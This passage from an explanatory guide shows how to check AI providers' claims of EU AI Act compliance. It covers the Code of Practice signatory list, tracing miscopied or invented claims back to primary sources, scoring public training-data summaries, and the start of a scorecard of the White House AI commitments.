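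| Status on the Commission's list | Summaries found, none missing | Some found, some missing | None found, some missing | Not on the tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code (21) | 4: Aleph Alpha, Domyn, Fastweb, Pleias | 9: Amazon, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 4: Almawave, IBM, ServiceNow, WRITER | 4: AI Studio Delta, Dweve, LINAGORA, Open Hippo |
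| Signed one chapter (1) | 1: xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not on the list | 14, including ByteDance, DeepSeek, Meta and NVIDIA | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

Companies that signed the whole Code account for 53 of the 80 summaries, xAI for two, and the 14 providers that aren't on the list for the remaining 25. All 46 missing summaries belong to full signatories. Google is missing the most, with 14, followed by Anthropic with six.

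Signatories look worse at publishing than other companies, but this is more likely because AIAL looked for gaps mainly among signatories. Alibaba, whose Qwen models anyone can download, is not on the tracker at all. If other companies outside the Code were added only when they had published something, the table omits those that published nothing and makes non-signatories look better than they are.

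Whether signatories publish more often than other providers depends on how many of the others owe a summary but have published nothing. AIAL names 17 of the full signatories, and 13 of them (76%) have published at least one summary. Among providers that aren't on the list, 14 have published one and an unknown number, N, owe one but haven't, so their rate is roughly 14 ÷ (14 + N). If N is four, that is 78%, slightly above the signatories' rate. If N is five, it is 74%, slightly below. Many companies release general-purpose models, so N could easily be five or more, and signatories may well be more likely to publish. To find out, someone would have to list providers without regard to who had signed, then search equally hard for each one's summaries.

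The quality of the summaries doesn't differ much between signatories and other providers either. Five of the 13 signatories with summaries have at least one that AIAL graded B or better for transparency, compared with six of the 14 providers not on the signatory list. AIAL credits two good summaries to OpenLLM France, which may be a project of the signatory LINAGORA. If so, the figures become six of 14 for signatories and five of 13 for the others.

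The table supports two narrower conclusions. Some companies publish summaries without signing the Code. AIAL found four from ByteDance, three from Meta, two from NVIDIA and one from DeepSeek. Signing also doesn't seem to guarantee publication, since AIAL found no summaries for any of the ten models it lists from the signatories IBM, Almawave, WRITER and ServiceNow.

The second conclusion is less certain, because a summary that AIAL couldn't find may still exist. AIAL calls its analysis preliminary and asks readers to send in any summaries it missed. It says finding them was the hardest part of the work, since providers have no consistent way of publishing them. Before recording "not met" against IBM, a checker would have to repeat the search and ask the company.

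A company may also dispute that a model needs its own summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if its developer used ten times the usual threshold of computation to train it. Almawave's Velvet 2B Speech, one of the 46, may or may not be general-purpose, depending on what else it can do. Sometimes one summary covers several models, as NVIDIA's does for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family. AIAL found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Terra or Sol, so a checker should see whether the Luna summary covers those two models before concluding that they lack one.

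This test also checks something signatories didn't promise. The Commission covers the public summary in a separate template, not in the Code's three chapters, so a signatory that fails to publish a summary may be breaking the law but isn't breaking a commitment it made by signing. A more direct test would use a measure from the Code itself, such as the requirement to publish a contact point for information requests. Anyone could check all 21 companies for one in an afternoon.

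### What the list is good for

A public list of signatories is useful mainly because it gives outsiders specific commitments to hold a company to. The Code's commitments are much more precise than the Act's duties, and a signatory can't easily claim that it never accepted them. If a company hasn't signed, outsiders may not know which measures it has chosen instead, because its explanation goes to the AI Office. The list also gives the AI Office a basis for enforcement. Article 56 requires the Office to aim for regular reports from participants on what they have done and the results, which it can compare with their commitments.

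The argument against treating a signature as evidence of compliance is that a company gets credit for signing before it has done anything. The Commission's guidelines say that signatories will benefit from "increased trust from the Commission and other stakeholders" because they will be transparent about their measures. That is a prediction, and much of what signatories disclose goes to the AI Office and not to the public. If the Office also sends signatories fewer requests for information, a signatory that neglects its commitments could escape notice for longer than a company that never signed. How strongly a signature suggests compliance depends on how many non-compliant companies would also sign, which nobody has measured.

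The list is still useful for deciding what to check. For a company that signed the whole Code, a checker can start with the Code's measures and ask for evidence of each. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so the checker has to ask what it does instead about transparency and copyright. For Meta, which didn't sign, the checker can start with the Act itself and first ask for the gap analysis, if Meta has done one and is willing to share it.

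## Tracing a compliance claim to its source

Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, but on 7 August 2025 the law firm EM Law (2025) named it among the Code's confirmed signatories. A copy of the page from August 2026 still included Meta. A reader can settle the question in a minute by checking the Commission's own list of signatories.

Most people encounter compliance claims second-hand, in a news article, a consultant's blog post or a vendor's reply to a questionnaire. Before assessing such a claim, a checker should find out who first made it and exactly what they wrote.

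### How to trace a claim

1. Copy the claim word for word and archive the page.
2. Follow the page's links and source list backwards. If it has none, search for its most unusual phrase or number in quotation marks.
3. Find the earliest dated page that makes the claim. Publishers can edit a page or change its date, so compare the date with the first copy in a web archive.
4. Open the primary document. For a legal duty, this is the text of the law as it stood on the relevant date. For an event, it is a statement from someone involved, or a report by a journalist who spoke to them.
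5. Compare the wording at each step and record what each writer dropped, added or replaced.
6. Give separate verdicts on the original claim and the altered one.

The fifth step needs the most care, because one word can change the meaning. The European Commission wrote that if signatories didn't carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office "will not necessarily consider them to have broken their commitments". The technology site algeriatech.news wrote that such signatories "were not treated as in breach". Leaving out "necessarily" turns a policy that gave the Office some discretion into a blanket exemption.

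The earliest page a checker can find may not be the original, but the checker can often show that a claim is wrong without finding out who first got it wrong.

### From "intent to adhere" to "presumption of compliance"

Signatories to the Code get no presumption of compliance, as the previous section explained, but the same site describes the Code as having a "built-in presumption of compliance" for them. The table compares the official wording with three later versions.

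| Source | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, invitation of 17 July 2025 | Signatories "signal their intent to adhere" | (official wording) |
| European Commission, text of Article 53(4) | Providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance | (official wording) |
| European Commission, page on the Code | Signatories "can show they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the code" | (official wording) |
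| EM Law, 7 August 2025 | Signatories "can demonstrate compliance with the above obligations" | The need to adhere to the Code is gone |
| Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), 4 September 2025 | The Code "presents one option" for demonstrating compliance | Close to the official wording |
| algeriatech.news, before August 2026 | Signatories have a "built-in presumption of compliance" | A legal presumption has appeared |

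EM Law's sentence is very close to the Commission's, but it omits the last five words, "by adhering to the code". Without them, signing seems to be enough to show compliance, whereas in the Commission's version a company shows compliance through what it does after signing.

The misuse of "presumption" is probably an honest mistake. Article 53(4) mentions codes of practice in one sentence and, in the next, grants a presumption of conformity to providers that comply with harmonised standards, so someone summarising it quickly could easily attach the presumption to the codes instead.

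algeriatech.news lists Latham & Watkins among its sources, but the law firm's article contains no such presumption. It warns that complying with the Code "does not exclude the imposition of fines". The site lists four other sources as well, so the phrase may have come from one of those or from the site's own writer. A finished record of the trace might read: "Claim that signatories have a presumption of compliance: contradicted by Article 53(4). Not in Latham & Watkins, which the page lists as a source. Origin not shown."

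A checker who stops at a good secondary source may correct one error but pick up another. The law firm Latham & Watkins wrote that the Code had gained "general validity" through its endorsement in August 2025, but that would have required an implementing act.

algeriatech.news also leaves out an exception. It tells readers that from 2 August 2026 the Commission will enforce all obligations for providers, without mentioning the extra year for older models that appears in the original press release, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

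### High-risk rules that were not yet in force

*EU AI Act's €35M Fines Hit Unprepared Firms August 2, 2026* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 August 2026 that most companies were unprepared for the AI Act. The article's description, the text search engines often show under a page's title, reads that the Act "began full enforcement for high-risk systems on August 2, 2026".

The National Law Review reported that the Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the compliance date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include those used in hiring or credit scoring. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same new date.

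Mills's article also reports the postponement, but several paragraphs down, so readers can't spot the error from the search result alone. The body is also inconsistent about the postponement, later referring to compliance demands for high-risk AI that are "now in effect".

The claim was correct until the Omnibus took effect, because 2 August 2026 was then the legal date for these high-risk rules. Any article from that spring would have given that date, so someone who copied one in August could have repeated a claim that was no longer true. One phrase suggests that Mills may have reused older text in this way. Mills describes the Act as having entered into force "over 18 months ago", when more than two years had passed. The phrase would have fit better in about February 2026. This doesn't prove that Mills reused older text, but an out-of-date phrase is a good reason to check every other date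 on a page.

Mills also writes that the Omnibus "became law on June 29, 2026". According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, that was the day the Council of the EU adopted it. The EU published the law on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The difference mattered because if publication had been delayed by another ten days or so, the original deadline would have passed before the postponement took effect.

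The headline figure of €35 million also needs checking. It is the maximum fine for prohibited practices, as Mills explains in the body, not for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models.

The Commission's online copy of the AI Act labels the passages that the Omnibus added or amended, which makes this kind of claim easy to check. A checker should use that copy, or another consolidated version, instead of the text the EU first published in 2024.

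The date alone can raise doubts about a claim. Mammoth Times' *The Brussels Reckoning* (2026), a story on a local newspaper's business feed, described the AI Office as being in "a period of aggressive enforcement" by 16 January 2026, more than six months before its powers over model providers began. AI Security Wire's *EU AI Act*, which was online by May 2026, reported that the Office had issued notices to organisations using high-risk systems without the required assessments. Nobody could have breached that requirement yet under either the old timetable or the new one.

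### A complaint with an invented law

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework. Moynihan (2026), in *California's AI Safety Law Gets Its First Test Case*, attributes the accusation to the "Center for AI Accountability" and lists three allegations: a missing safety assessment, inadequate disclosure of capabilities and an unregistered incident protocol. Moynihan does not mention the alleged breach of OpenAI's own framework.

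The law has changed even more than the complaint.

| Subject | Moynihan's article | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Training took more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Before release | File a safety assessment with a state board at least 30 days ahead | Publish a transparency report on the developer's website by the time of release |
| State body | California AI Safety Board, with a public registry | No such board; developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services |
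| Section numbers | 4.2(a), 5.1(c), 7.3, 11.4 and 12.1 | Main duties begin at section 22757.10 of the Business and Professions Code |
| Maximum fine | $25 million per violation for companies with revenue above $10 billion | $1 million per violation for large developers |

By Moynihan's figures, three violations could cost OpenAI $75 million. Under the actual law, the maximum would be $3 million.

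One row of the table is right, which makes the other rows more likely to mislead. A reader who checked only the 10²⁶ threshold would have trusted the article. The section numbers also make the article seem reliable, because they look as if they must have come from the statute. But they are the easiest part to check, since a search of the statute for "4.2(a)" finds nothing.

A reader could also have spotted problems without reading the law. Moynihan names the state's attorney general as Maria Ramirez, but Rob Bonta held the office. The article also dates OpenAI's last filing with the board to October 2025, before the law took effect in January 2026.

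The article appeared on a site called Synthetic, and invented institutions with precise section numbers are a familiar error in text from language models. This suggests that a model may have written the article, but doesn't prove it. How it was written matters little to a checker, because a person could have invented the same details, and the checker would compare them with the statute in the same way.

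### One set of requests, several dates

The AI Office's first formal requests for information are a milder example. On 26 August 2026, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported, based on an interview with Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, that the Commission had sent the requests that week. It said that some developers of the most advanced models were asked about safety and security, and more than 30 companies about copyright.

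Six weeks later, Mills (2026) wrote in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that on 1 September the Commission had sent requests covering safety, security and copyright to more than 30 companies. This merges the two groups, so a reader would think all the companies had to answer questions about security.

The date is probably wrong too. Mätzler, whose firm saw the process at first hand, gives 24 August, a Monday, which fits Euractiv's "this week". Mills seems to have mistaken the day of the announcement for the day of the requests. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday briefing on 1 September, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) carried a written statement from Virkkunen the same day.

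Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately. Anyone skimming the article could mistake these five companies for the recipients. Nemko Digital, which sells compliance services, did not make that mistake when it retold the story in *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

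Two of the names were confirmed in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had received requests after their models got into other organisations' systems. A blogger who named them in August would have been right, but without evidence. A checker who recorded "recipients: not shown" in August should update the entry for those two companies, cite the Euronews report itself, and leave the other three unchanged.

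### Why wrong claims keep spreading

These examples show how a claim can change. They are included because they contain errors, so readers can't use them to estimate the error rate of compliance writing in general.

The simplest mechanism is copying without opening the source. *Read Before You Cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2003) measured this in science by counting repeated misprints. Among roughly 4,300 citations of one famous physics paper, 196 contained misprints, but only 45 of the misprints were distinct. One wrong page number appeared 78 times. People rarely make the same typing error independently, so most of those who misprinted the reference had evidently copied it from someone else's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about a fifth of those who cite a paper have read it. That figure may not hold for writing about AI law, but the method works there. If five websites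 give 29 June as the day the Omnibus became law, they probably share a source.

Machine-written summaries can make the problem worse by dropping qualifications. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain broad generalisations. The models are now well out of date, and they were tested on scientific texts, not legal ones. Still, dropping "necessarily" or "by adhering to the code" is the same type of error, and people clearly make it too.

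Commercial interest is another likely cause. Companies that sell compliance services benefit when readers believe a deadline has arrived and most firms have missed it. Mills's August article supports its claim that companies are unprepared mainly with an April report from Vision Compliance and a forecast by Kiteworks, which sells data-security software. The April report also predates the postponement, so it can't show how ready companies were for the timetable that applied in August.

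But a commercial motive is a reason to check a claim, not to reject it. Garrigues, which sells legal advice, gave the right dates for the Omnibus. Nemko Digital, which sells compliance services, described the information requests more accurately than Mills did.

### Questionnaires and badges

Companies often send a questionnaire to a supplier before buying its software. If one question is "Does your model comply with the EU AI Act?", the supplier will tick "yes", and the buyer will file the answer. The buyer may then assure its own customers that it uses a compliant model. The supplier's own claim now looks like the result of a check, although nobody has checked it. There is no evidence here of how often buyers accept a "yes" without evidence, but the form makes it easy to do so.

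The site algeriatech.news sensibly advises buyers to check whether a vendor has signed the Code and whether its documentation is available. But a buyer who also believed the site's claim about a presumption of compliance might stop after the first check.

A better questionnaire asks for things that the buyer can inspect:

- Which model will the product use, and when did its provider first place it on the EU market?
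- Where is the public summary for that model?
- Which chapters of the Code has the provider signed?
- If the buyer will build the model into its own system, where is the documentation that the Act entitles it to?

The site also suggests putting warranties about AI Act compliance in the contract. A warranty is still the vendor's own statement, but it deserves a little more weight than a ticked box because a false one can cost the vendor money.

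A badge on a website similarly doesn't show which product the certifier examined, against what standard, or when, and the examination may not have taken place at all. TRUSTe, an American company, sold privacy seals for websites to display and told the public that it recertified the holders every year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. This single case from outside the AI industry doesn't show how common the practice is among companies that certify AI providers.

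A checker who finds a badge should look for the certificate behind it and confirm it with the body that issued it, not with the company displaying the badge. The certificate should name the organisation, the product or activity examined, the standard and the period covered. If a provider answers a question about copyright with a certificate for information security, the question is still open even if the certificate is genuine.

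## Checking a required public document: the training-data summary

An outsider who sees a badge or a ticked box still needs the document behind it. For training data, that document is the public summary, which should already be online. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab and Mozilla have checked dozens of these summaries, a more thorough outside check than most other duties in the Act have received. They also published their questions, weights and scores so others can check their work.

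### What the template asks for

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not material that a model merely looks up while answering a question.

Section 1 of the template identifies the provider, the model, the date it reached the EU market and any existing model it was built from. The provider also ticks a size range for each type of data, such as text or images. The ranges are very wide. The middle one for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a 10,000-fold difference.

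Section 2 covers the sources, and the detail it requires depends on where the data came from.

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Only whether it has such licences, and for which types of data |
| Other private datasets | The main ones by name if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
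| Pages collected by its own crawlers | Crawler names, purposes, behaviour and dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which of its services |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |
| Anything else | A description in prose |

Smaller companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. In Section 3, the provider explains how it respected rights reservations and what it did to keep illegal content out.

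Even an honest and complete summary can leave out a lot. Providers have to name only large public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3% of their public data of that type, so no provider has to name more than 33 for text. A provider that trained on 34 public text datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them. The domain list has a bigger gap, because it covers only pages that the provider or its contractors crawled. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, counts as a public dataset, so a provider that took all its web text from there doesn't have to list any domains.

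Maynard, who collected the published summaries independently, calls the template "deliberately modest" in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* objects to the template's broad ranges, which replaced the exact figures on size and composition that the group had proposed. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) makes the more basic objection that a list of contents doesn't show the practices, standards and reasons that shaped the system. A checker can't count these objections against a provider that filled in the template properly.

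### How the researchers score a summary

Blankvoort and colleagues split the template into single pieces of information and wrote 242 questions about them. The box for the provider's name and contact details, for example, produces four questions:

- Is there a name?
- Does it identify a particular organisation?
- Are there contact details?
- Do they lead somewhere more specific than the general company address?

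Each question belongs to one of six quality dimensions. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score, which is meant to show whether a rightsholder or anyone else could act on the information.

An answer scores 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or inadequate. The scorer multiplies that score by the question's weight, which ranges from 1 for the format of a date to 25 for questions about the list of crawled domains. The scorer leaves out questions that don't apply, so a provider that used no synthetic data doesn't lose points for not describing it.

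The result is a percentage and a letter grade. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* sets the minimum for an A+ at 95%, A at 90%, B+ at 80%, B at 75%, C+ at 60%, C at 50%, D+ at 40% and D at 25%. Anything lower is an F. The researchers chose the weights themselves by discussing how much it would matter if each piece of information were missing.

### The first five documents

In January 2026 the team looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI. They used search engines and AI search tools, and checked model repositories, legal pages and technical reports, but found none. In a wider search, they found four summaries, all from small or open-source developers, and a similar document from Microsoft.

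| Model | Transparency | Usefulness | Plain average of the eight transparency section scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.90% (A) | 97.14% (A+) | 95.21% |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88.02% (B+) | 71.11% (C+) | 93.17% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 86.97% (B+) | 94.74% (A) | 92.51% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.50% (B+) | 86.01% (B+) | 86.32% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.30% (D) | 24.54% (F) | 34.51% |

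Hugging Face lost some points for minor problems. It had put information about synthetic data in the wrong box, and its web page was hard to save. Microsoft's document had bigger problems. Whole parts were missing, and when asked whether it had used public data, the company wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

Phi-4's grade still isn't evidence that Microsoft broke the law. The file was called a "data summary" and didn't mention Article 53, so Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant it as the official summary. They scored it because people looking for the official summary would probably assume this was it. The official summary also isn't due until August 2027, because Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024.

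### Recomputing Phi-4's score

The last column of the table doesn't match the transparency scores, although the paper describes the overall score as the average of the section scores. For Phi-4, that average would be:

(87.04 + 70.59 + 3.70 + 53.85 + 0 + 0 + 8.89 + 52.00) ÷ 8 = 34.51%

The published figure is 33.30%. The scorecards in the paper's appendix end in a row labelled "Sum", and the AI Accountability Lab's methodology page gives the formula for this row. The team divides the total points a summary earned by the total it could have earned, so sections with more available points count for more.

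The paper gives percentages and weights but not points, though a reader can work most of the points out. In the section on data processing, Phi-4 scored 100% for clarity, 0% for completeness, 100% for consistency and 50% for correctness. Given the weights of the required questions, those percentages equal 18 out of 18 points, 0 out of 18, 3 out of 3 and 18 out of 36. The total is 39 out of 75, which is exactly the published 52%. Averaging the four percentages would give 62.5% instead. Adding up points in the same way also gives a total for the whole document.

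| Section | Points earned | Points available | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document as a whole | 23.5 | 27 | 87.04% |
| General information | 72 | 102 | 70.59% |
| Public datasets | 5 | 135 | 3.70% |
| Private datasets | 7 | 13 | 53.85% |
| Crawled data | 0 | 6 | 0% |
| User data | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| Synthetic and other data | 8 | 90 | 8.89% |
| Data processing | 39 | 75 | 52.00% |
| **Total** | **154.5** | **464** | **33.30%** |

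This reconstruction matches every section score and the total. It doesn't match Phi-4's combined clarity score, which is 28.89% in the paper but 30.23% when calculated from the points, so one of these figures may be slightly wrong. The gap arises mainly because Phi-4 did best on the document as a whole, which is worth only 27 points, and very badly on public datasets, which are worth 135.

The choice of method doesn't change Phi-4's grade, but it does change the grades of three of the other four. With a plain average, Apertus would rise from A to A+, and Bielik and Bria from B+ to A. Neither method is wrong, but a grade close to a boundary depends partly on which one is used.

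### From five documents to eighty

| Date in 2026 | Summaries found | Models judged to be missing one |
|---|---|---|
| January | 5, including Phi-4 | Not counted |
| 7 August | 39 | 20 |
| 2 December | 80 | 46 |

On 24 March, the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported only four providers with summaries. Most of the large developers therefore published between late March and early August, as the 2 August start of enforcement approached. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz had suspected that companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission couldn't enforce it. The timing fits that suspicion, but it would also fit companies that needed months to prepare and worked towards the enforcement date.

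The counts don't give a compliance rate. The summaries found made up 66% of the total in August (39 of 59) and 63% in December (80 of 126), but the December list includes Microsoft documents for models as old as Phi-1, from 2023, for which no summary is due yet. One document can also cover several models. In August the researchers said they planned to treat closely related models as separate in future, which would raise the number missing.

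Alibaba is one of several large Chinese developers absent from the tracker. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported finding a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, and named six other Chinese companies that had recently released models. By December, DeepSeek and Tencent had published summaries, but the tracker didn't list Baidu, Xiaomi or Huawei, even as missing a summary.

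The grades have been mediocre. Of the 64 summaries that AIAL had graded by December, 46 got a C+ or C for transparency. Only 13 got a B+ or better, and none of those came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or Mistral. All six graded summaries from OpenAI and all eight from Anthropic got a D+ for usefulness.

### What is wrong with the summaries

The August review found the same defects in many companies' summaries. The table compares the main ones with the Commission's instructions and gives the verdict a checker could defend for each.

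| Defect | What the Commission asks for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is hard to find | Clearly visible on the provider's official website, and alongside the model wherever it is distributed | Publication met, placement not met |
| One document for a whole model family | Allowed if the content is identical for every model and the document names each one | Not met for a model it doesn't name, unless that model has its own summary |
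| Common Crawl with no version | A name and link for each large public dataset | Partly met |
| No list of crawled domains | The top 10% of domains by amount of content | Not met if the provider trained on pages it crawled |
| No crawler names | The name or identifier of each crawler | Not met if the provider used crawlers |
| "May" filter illegal content | A description of the measures taken | Not shown that the provider took the measure |

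Published summaries can be hard to find. OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. The researchers found the pages of Google, Anthropic and Mistral only after a long manual search, and partly by accident. In its *Recommendations*, the AI Accountability Lab proposes a central portal where the AI Office would host every summary. This would also make it much easier to confirm that a summary is missing.

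Google published a single training-data summary for a whole group of models, such as the "Gemini Pro family", even though the researchers believe Google trained these models in significantly different ways. A rightsholder reading such a summary can't tell which model used which data. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often showed real differences.

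The European Commission's rules on model families also help with the unresolved case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Accountability Lab suggested that Sol might not need its own summary if GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one, is its base model. Under the Commission's stricter notice, Sol needs its own summary if the two would differ at all, though it can cover only the extra training data and link to Luna's. If the summaries would be identical, one document is enough, but it has to name both models.

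Common Crawl publishes its archive in dated snapshots, each with a different collection of pages. A newspaper can look up whether its articles were in the snapshot a provider used, but only if it knows which snapshot that was. The template gives "snapshots of common crawl" as an example of a public dataset, which suggests that each snapshot is a separate dataset. A provider that lists only "Common Crawl" would therefore have a weak defence if it argued that the template asks for a name and a link, not a version.

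**Domains and crawlers.** As of August, no provider had listed the websites it crawled. Anthropic's summary contained no information about domains, although Reddit had sued the company in 2025, alleging that it scraped users' comments to train Claude. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear how to measure size and whether the top 10% of domains applied to each type of data separately or to all of it together. That is a reasonable complaint, and it could explain why two companies would rank domains differently, but not why a company would leave the list out.

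Leaving out a crawler's name causes a more immediate problem, because website owners need the name to block that crawler. Mistral was among the companies that left it out.

**Vague wording.** Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, and Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a given date. Both statements would be true whatever the company had done with most of its data. The summary for xAI's Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, although the template gives this as a main reason for filtering illegal content.

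### What the providers and the AI Office replied

According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were working on understanding the requirements, while Mistral did not respond. That was about six months after the Commission published the template and more than five months after the duty began. All three companies have since published summaries, so Google and OpenAI were not simply refusing, but neither disputed that summaries were missing. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission questioned whether the leading companies were complying.

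The researchers also asked the four providers with labelled summaries to discuss their results. Only the Apertus team had replied by the time the researchers wrote the paper. It accepted the criticisms and said it would take them into account in its next summary. The summary for Apertus v1.5 then got a B+ for transparency, one grade lower than the first summary.

The AI Office is now investigating the summaries, according to a Euractiv report that AIAL cites. It is unclear whether the Office's August requests for information included questions about them. An investigation doesn't mean the Office agrees with the researchers' grades. The Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether a particular book or photograph was in the training data, because the European Commission's notice rules out work-by-work assessments.

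### How much a grade can prove

A low grade can't establish a breach on its own, because the scoring goes beyond the law. Blankvoort and colleagues say they count the template's optional fields as mandatory, to reward providers that volunteer more than the minimum, so a provider could lose points for leaving an optional field blank. But the published scores suggest that they didn't always apply this rule. The 75 points available to Phi-4 for data processing equal the combined weights of the required questions, and a total of 75 also gives SmolLM3's score of 92%. If blank optional fields had counted, the total would have been 81 and Phi-4 would have scored 48%, not 52%. Anyone using the method should score required and optional fields separately.

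Because questions that don't apply are dropped from the score, a provider can score higher by ignoring the section on crawled data than by admitting to crawling and giving few details. Phi-4 got no points in this section but lost only 6 of the 464 points available, because most of the questions apply only to providers that say they used crawlers. If Microsoft had said it used them, further questions worth up to about 370 points would have applied.

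A provider that answers "no" when asked whether it used a type of data gets full marks for transparency on that question. Bria AI, which says it trained only on licensed data, scored 100% for transparency in all six sections on data sources and processing. There is no reason to think Bria's answers are false, but a company that had crawled much of the web and answered "no" would have received the same marks for crawled data. The AI Accountability Lab acknowledges that the researchers assume an entry is correct unless something else in the summary contradicts it. So "correctness" in the scorecard mostly means that a reader could not see a mistake in the document. Finding out what a model was trained on requires testing the model itself or examining the company's records.

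For this reason, Blankvoort and colleagues went too far when they wrote that four of the first five summaries "clearly meet the AI Act's bar". Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that these providers filled in the template well. That undermines any argument that the template is impossible to complete, but it is weaker evidence that a large developer could complete it as easily, because several of the small providers had no crawlers to describe.

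Checks on the scoring were also limited. One researcher scored each summary, and a second then reviewed the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements in the first round, but this is weak evidence that the scores are reliable, because the second researcher had already seen the first one's answers. In the White House research, two people who scored separately often disagreed. Many of the 242 questions about the summaries, such as whether a box is filled in, are simpler than the questions in that research, but others require judging whether a description is clear to a layperson. Having two people independently score even ten summaries would show how much the grades depend on the scorer.

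The team acknowledges most of these limits, including that it had not yet tested the method with rightsholders or the AI Office. The limits affect the grades much more than the individual findings. For example, anyone can open a summary and check whether it names a crawler, and the answer doesn't depend on any weighting.

### A checklist for finding, archiving and scoring a summary

1. **Confirm that the summary is due.** Find the date the model reached the EU market. For a model from before 2 August 2025, an early summary may have gaps, which the European Commission says the provider should state and justify.
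2. **Search in several places.** Try the phrases "public summary of training content" and "Article 53(1)(d)" with the model's name. Then look at the model's page, its repository, the technical report, and the provider's legal and help pages. Write down each place and the date.
3. **Archive what turns up.** Save a PDF as well as a copy in a public web archive, and open both to make sure that no text is missing. Download any separate list of domains, because the provider could change it without changing the summary.
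4. **Match the document to the model.** Look for the exact name and version. If the summary refers to a base model, find that model's summary too.
5. **Compare it with the blank template.** The European Commission offers it as an editable document. Mark each required field as complete, vague, blank or not applicable, and keep the optional fields on a separate sheet.
6. **Start with the fields that people can act on.** These are the crawler names, the domain list, the dataset versions and the measures for respecting opt-outs. A summary that fails on all four is of little use to a rightsholder, whatever its total score.
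7. **Get a second score.** The second person should finish before seeing the first person's answers. Publish the points for each section with the total, and say how many questions didn't apply.
8. **Give separate verdicts on completeness and truth.** Unless there is outside evidence, the verdict on truth will usually be "not shown".
9. **Ask the provider about the gaps.** A rightsholder can also ask whether the provider scraped a particular domain that isn't on the list. The Commission recommends that providers answer such questions, though they don't have to.
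10. **Check again after six months.** If a provider keeps training a model on new data that changes the summary, it should update the document at least that often. Compare the new version with the archived one, since an entry that has disappeared may be more informative than one that was never there.

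## Scoring many companies from what they publish

Outsiders can compare many companies on many promises by building a scorecard. They turn each promise into questions, search for published answers and add up points. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani used this method to score the 15 companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They published a reason for each of their 480 scores, so other people can check the work.

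### From eight commitments to 30 points

The researchers divided each commitment into two to seven yes-or-no indicators worth one point each.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 50% |
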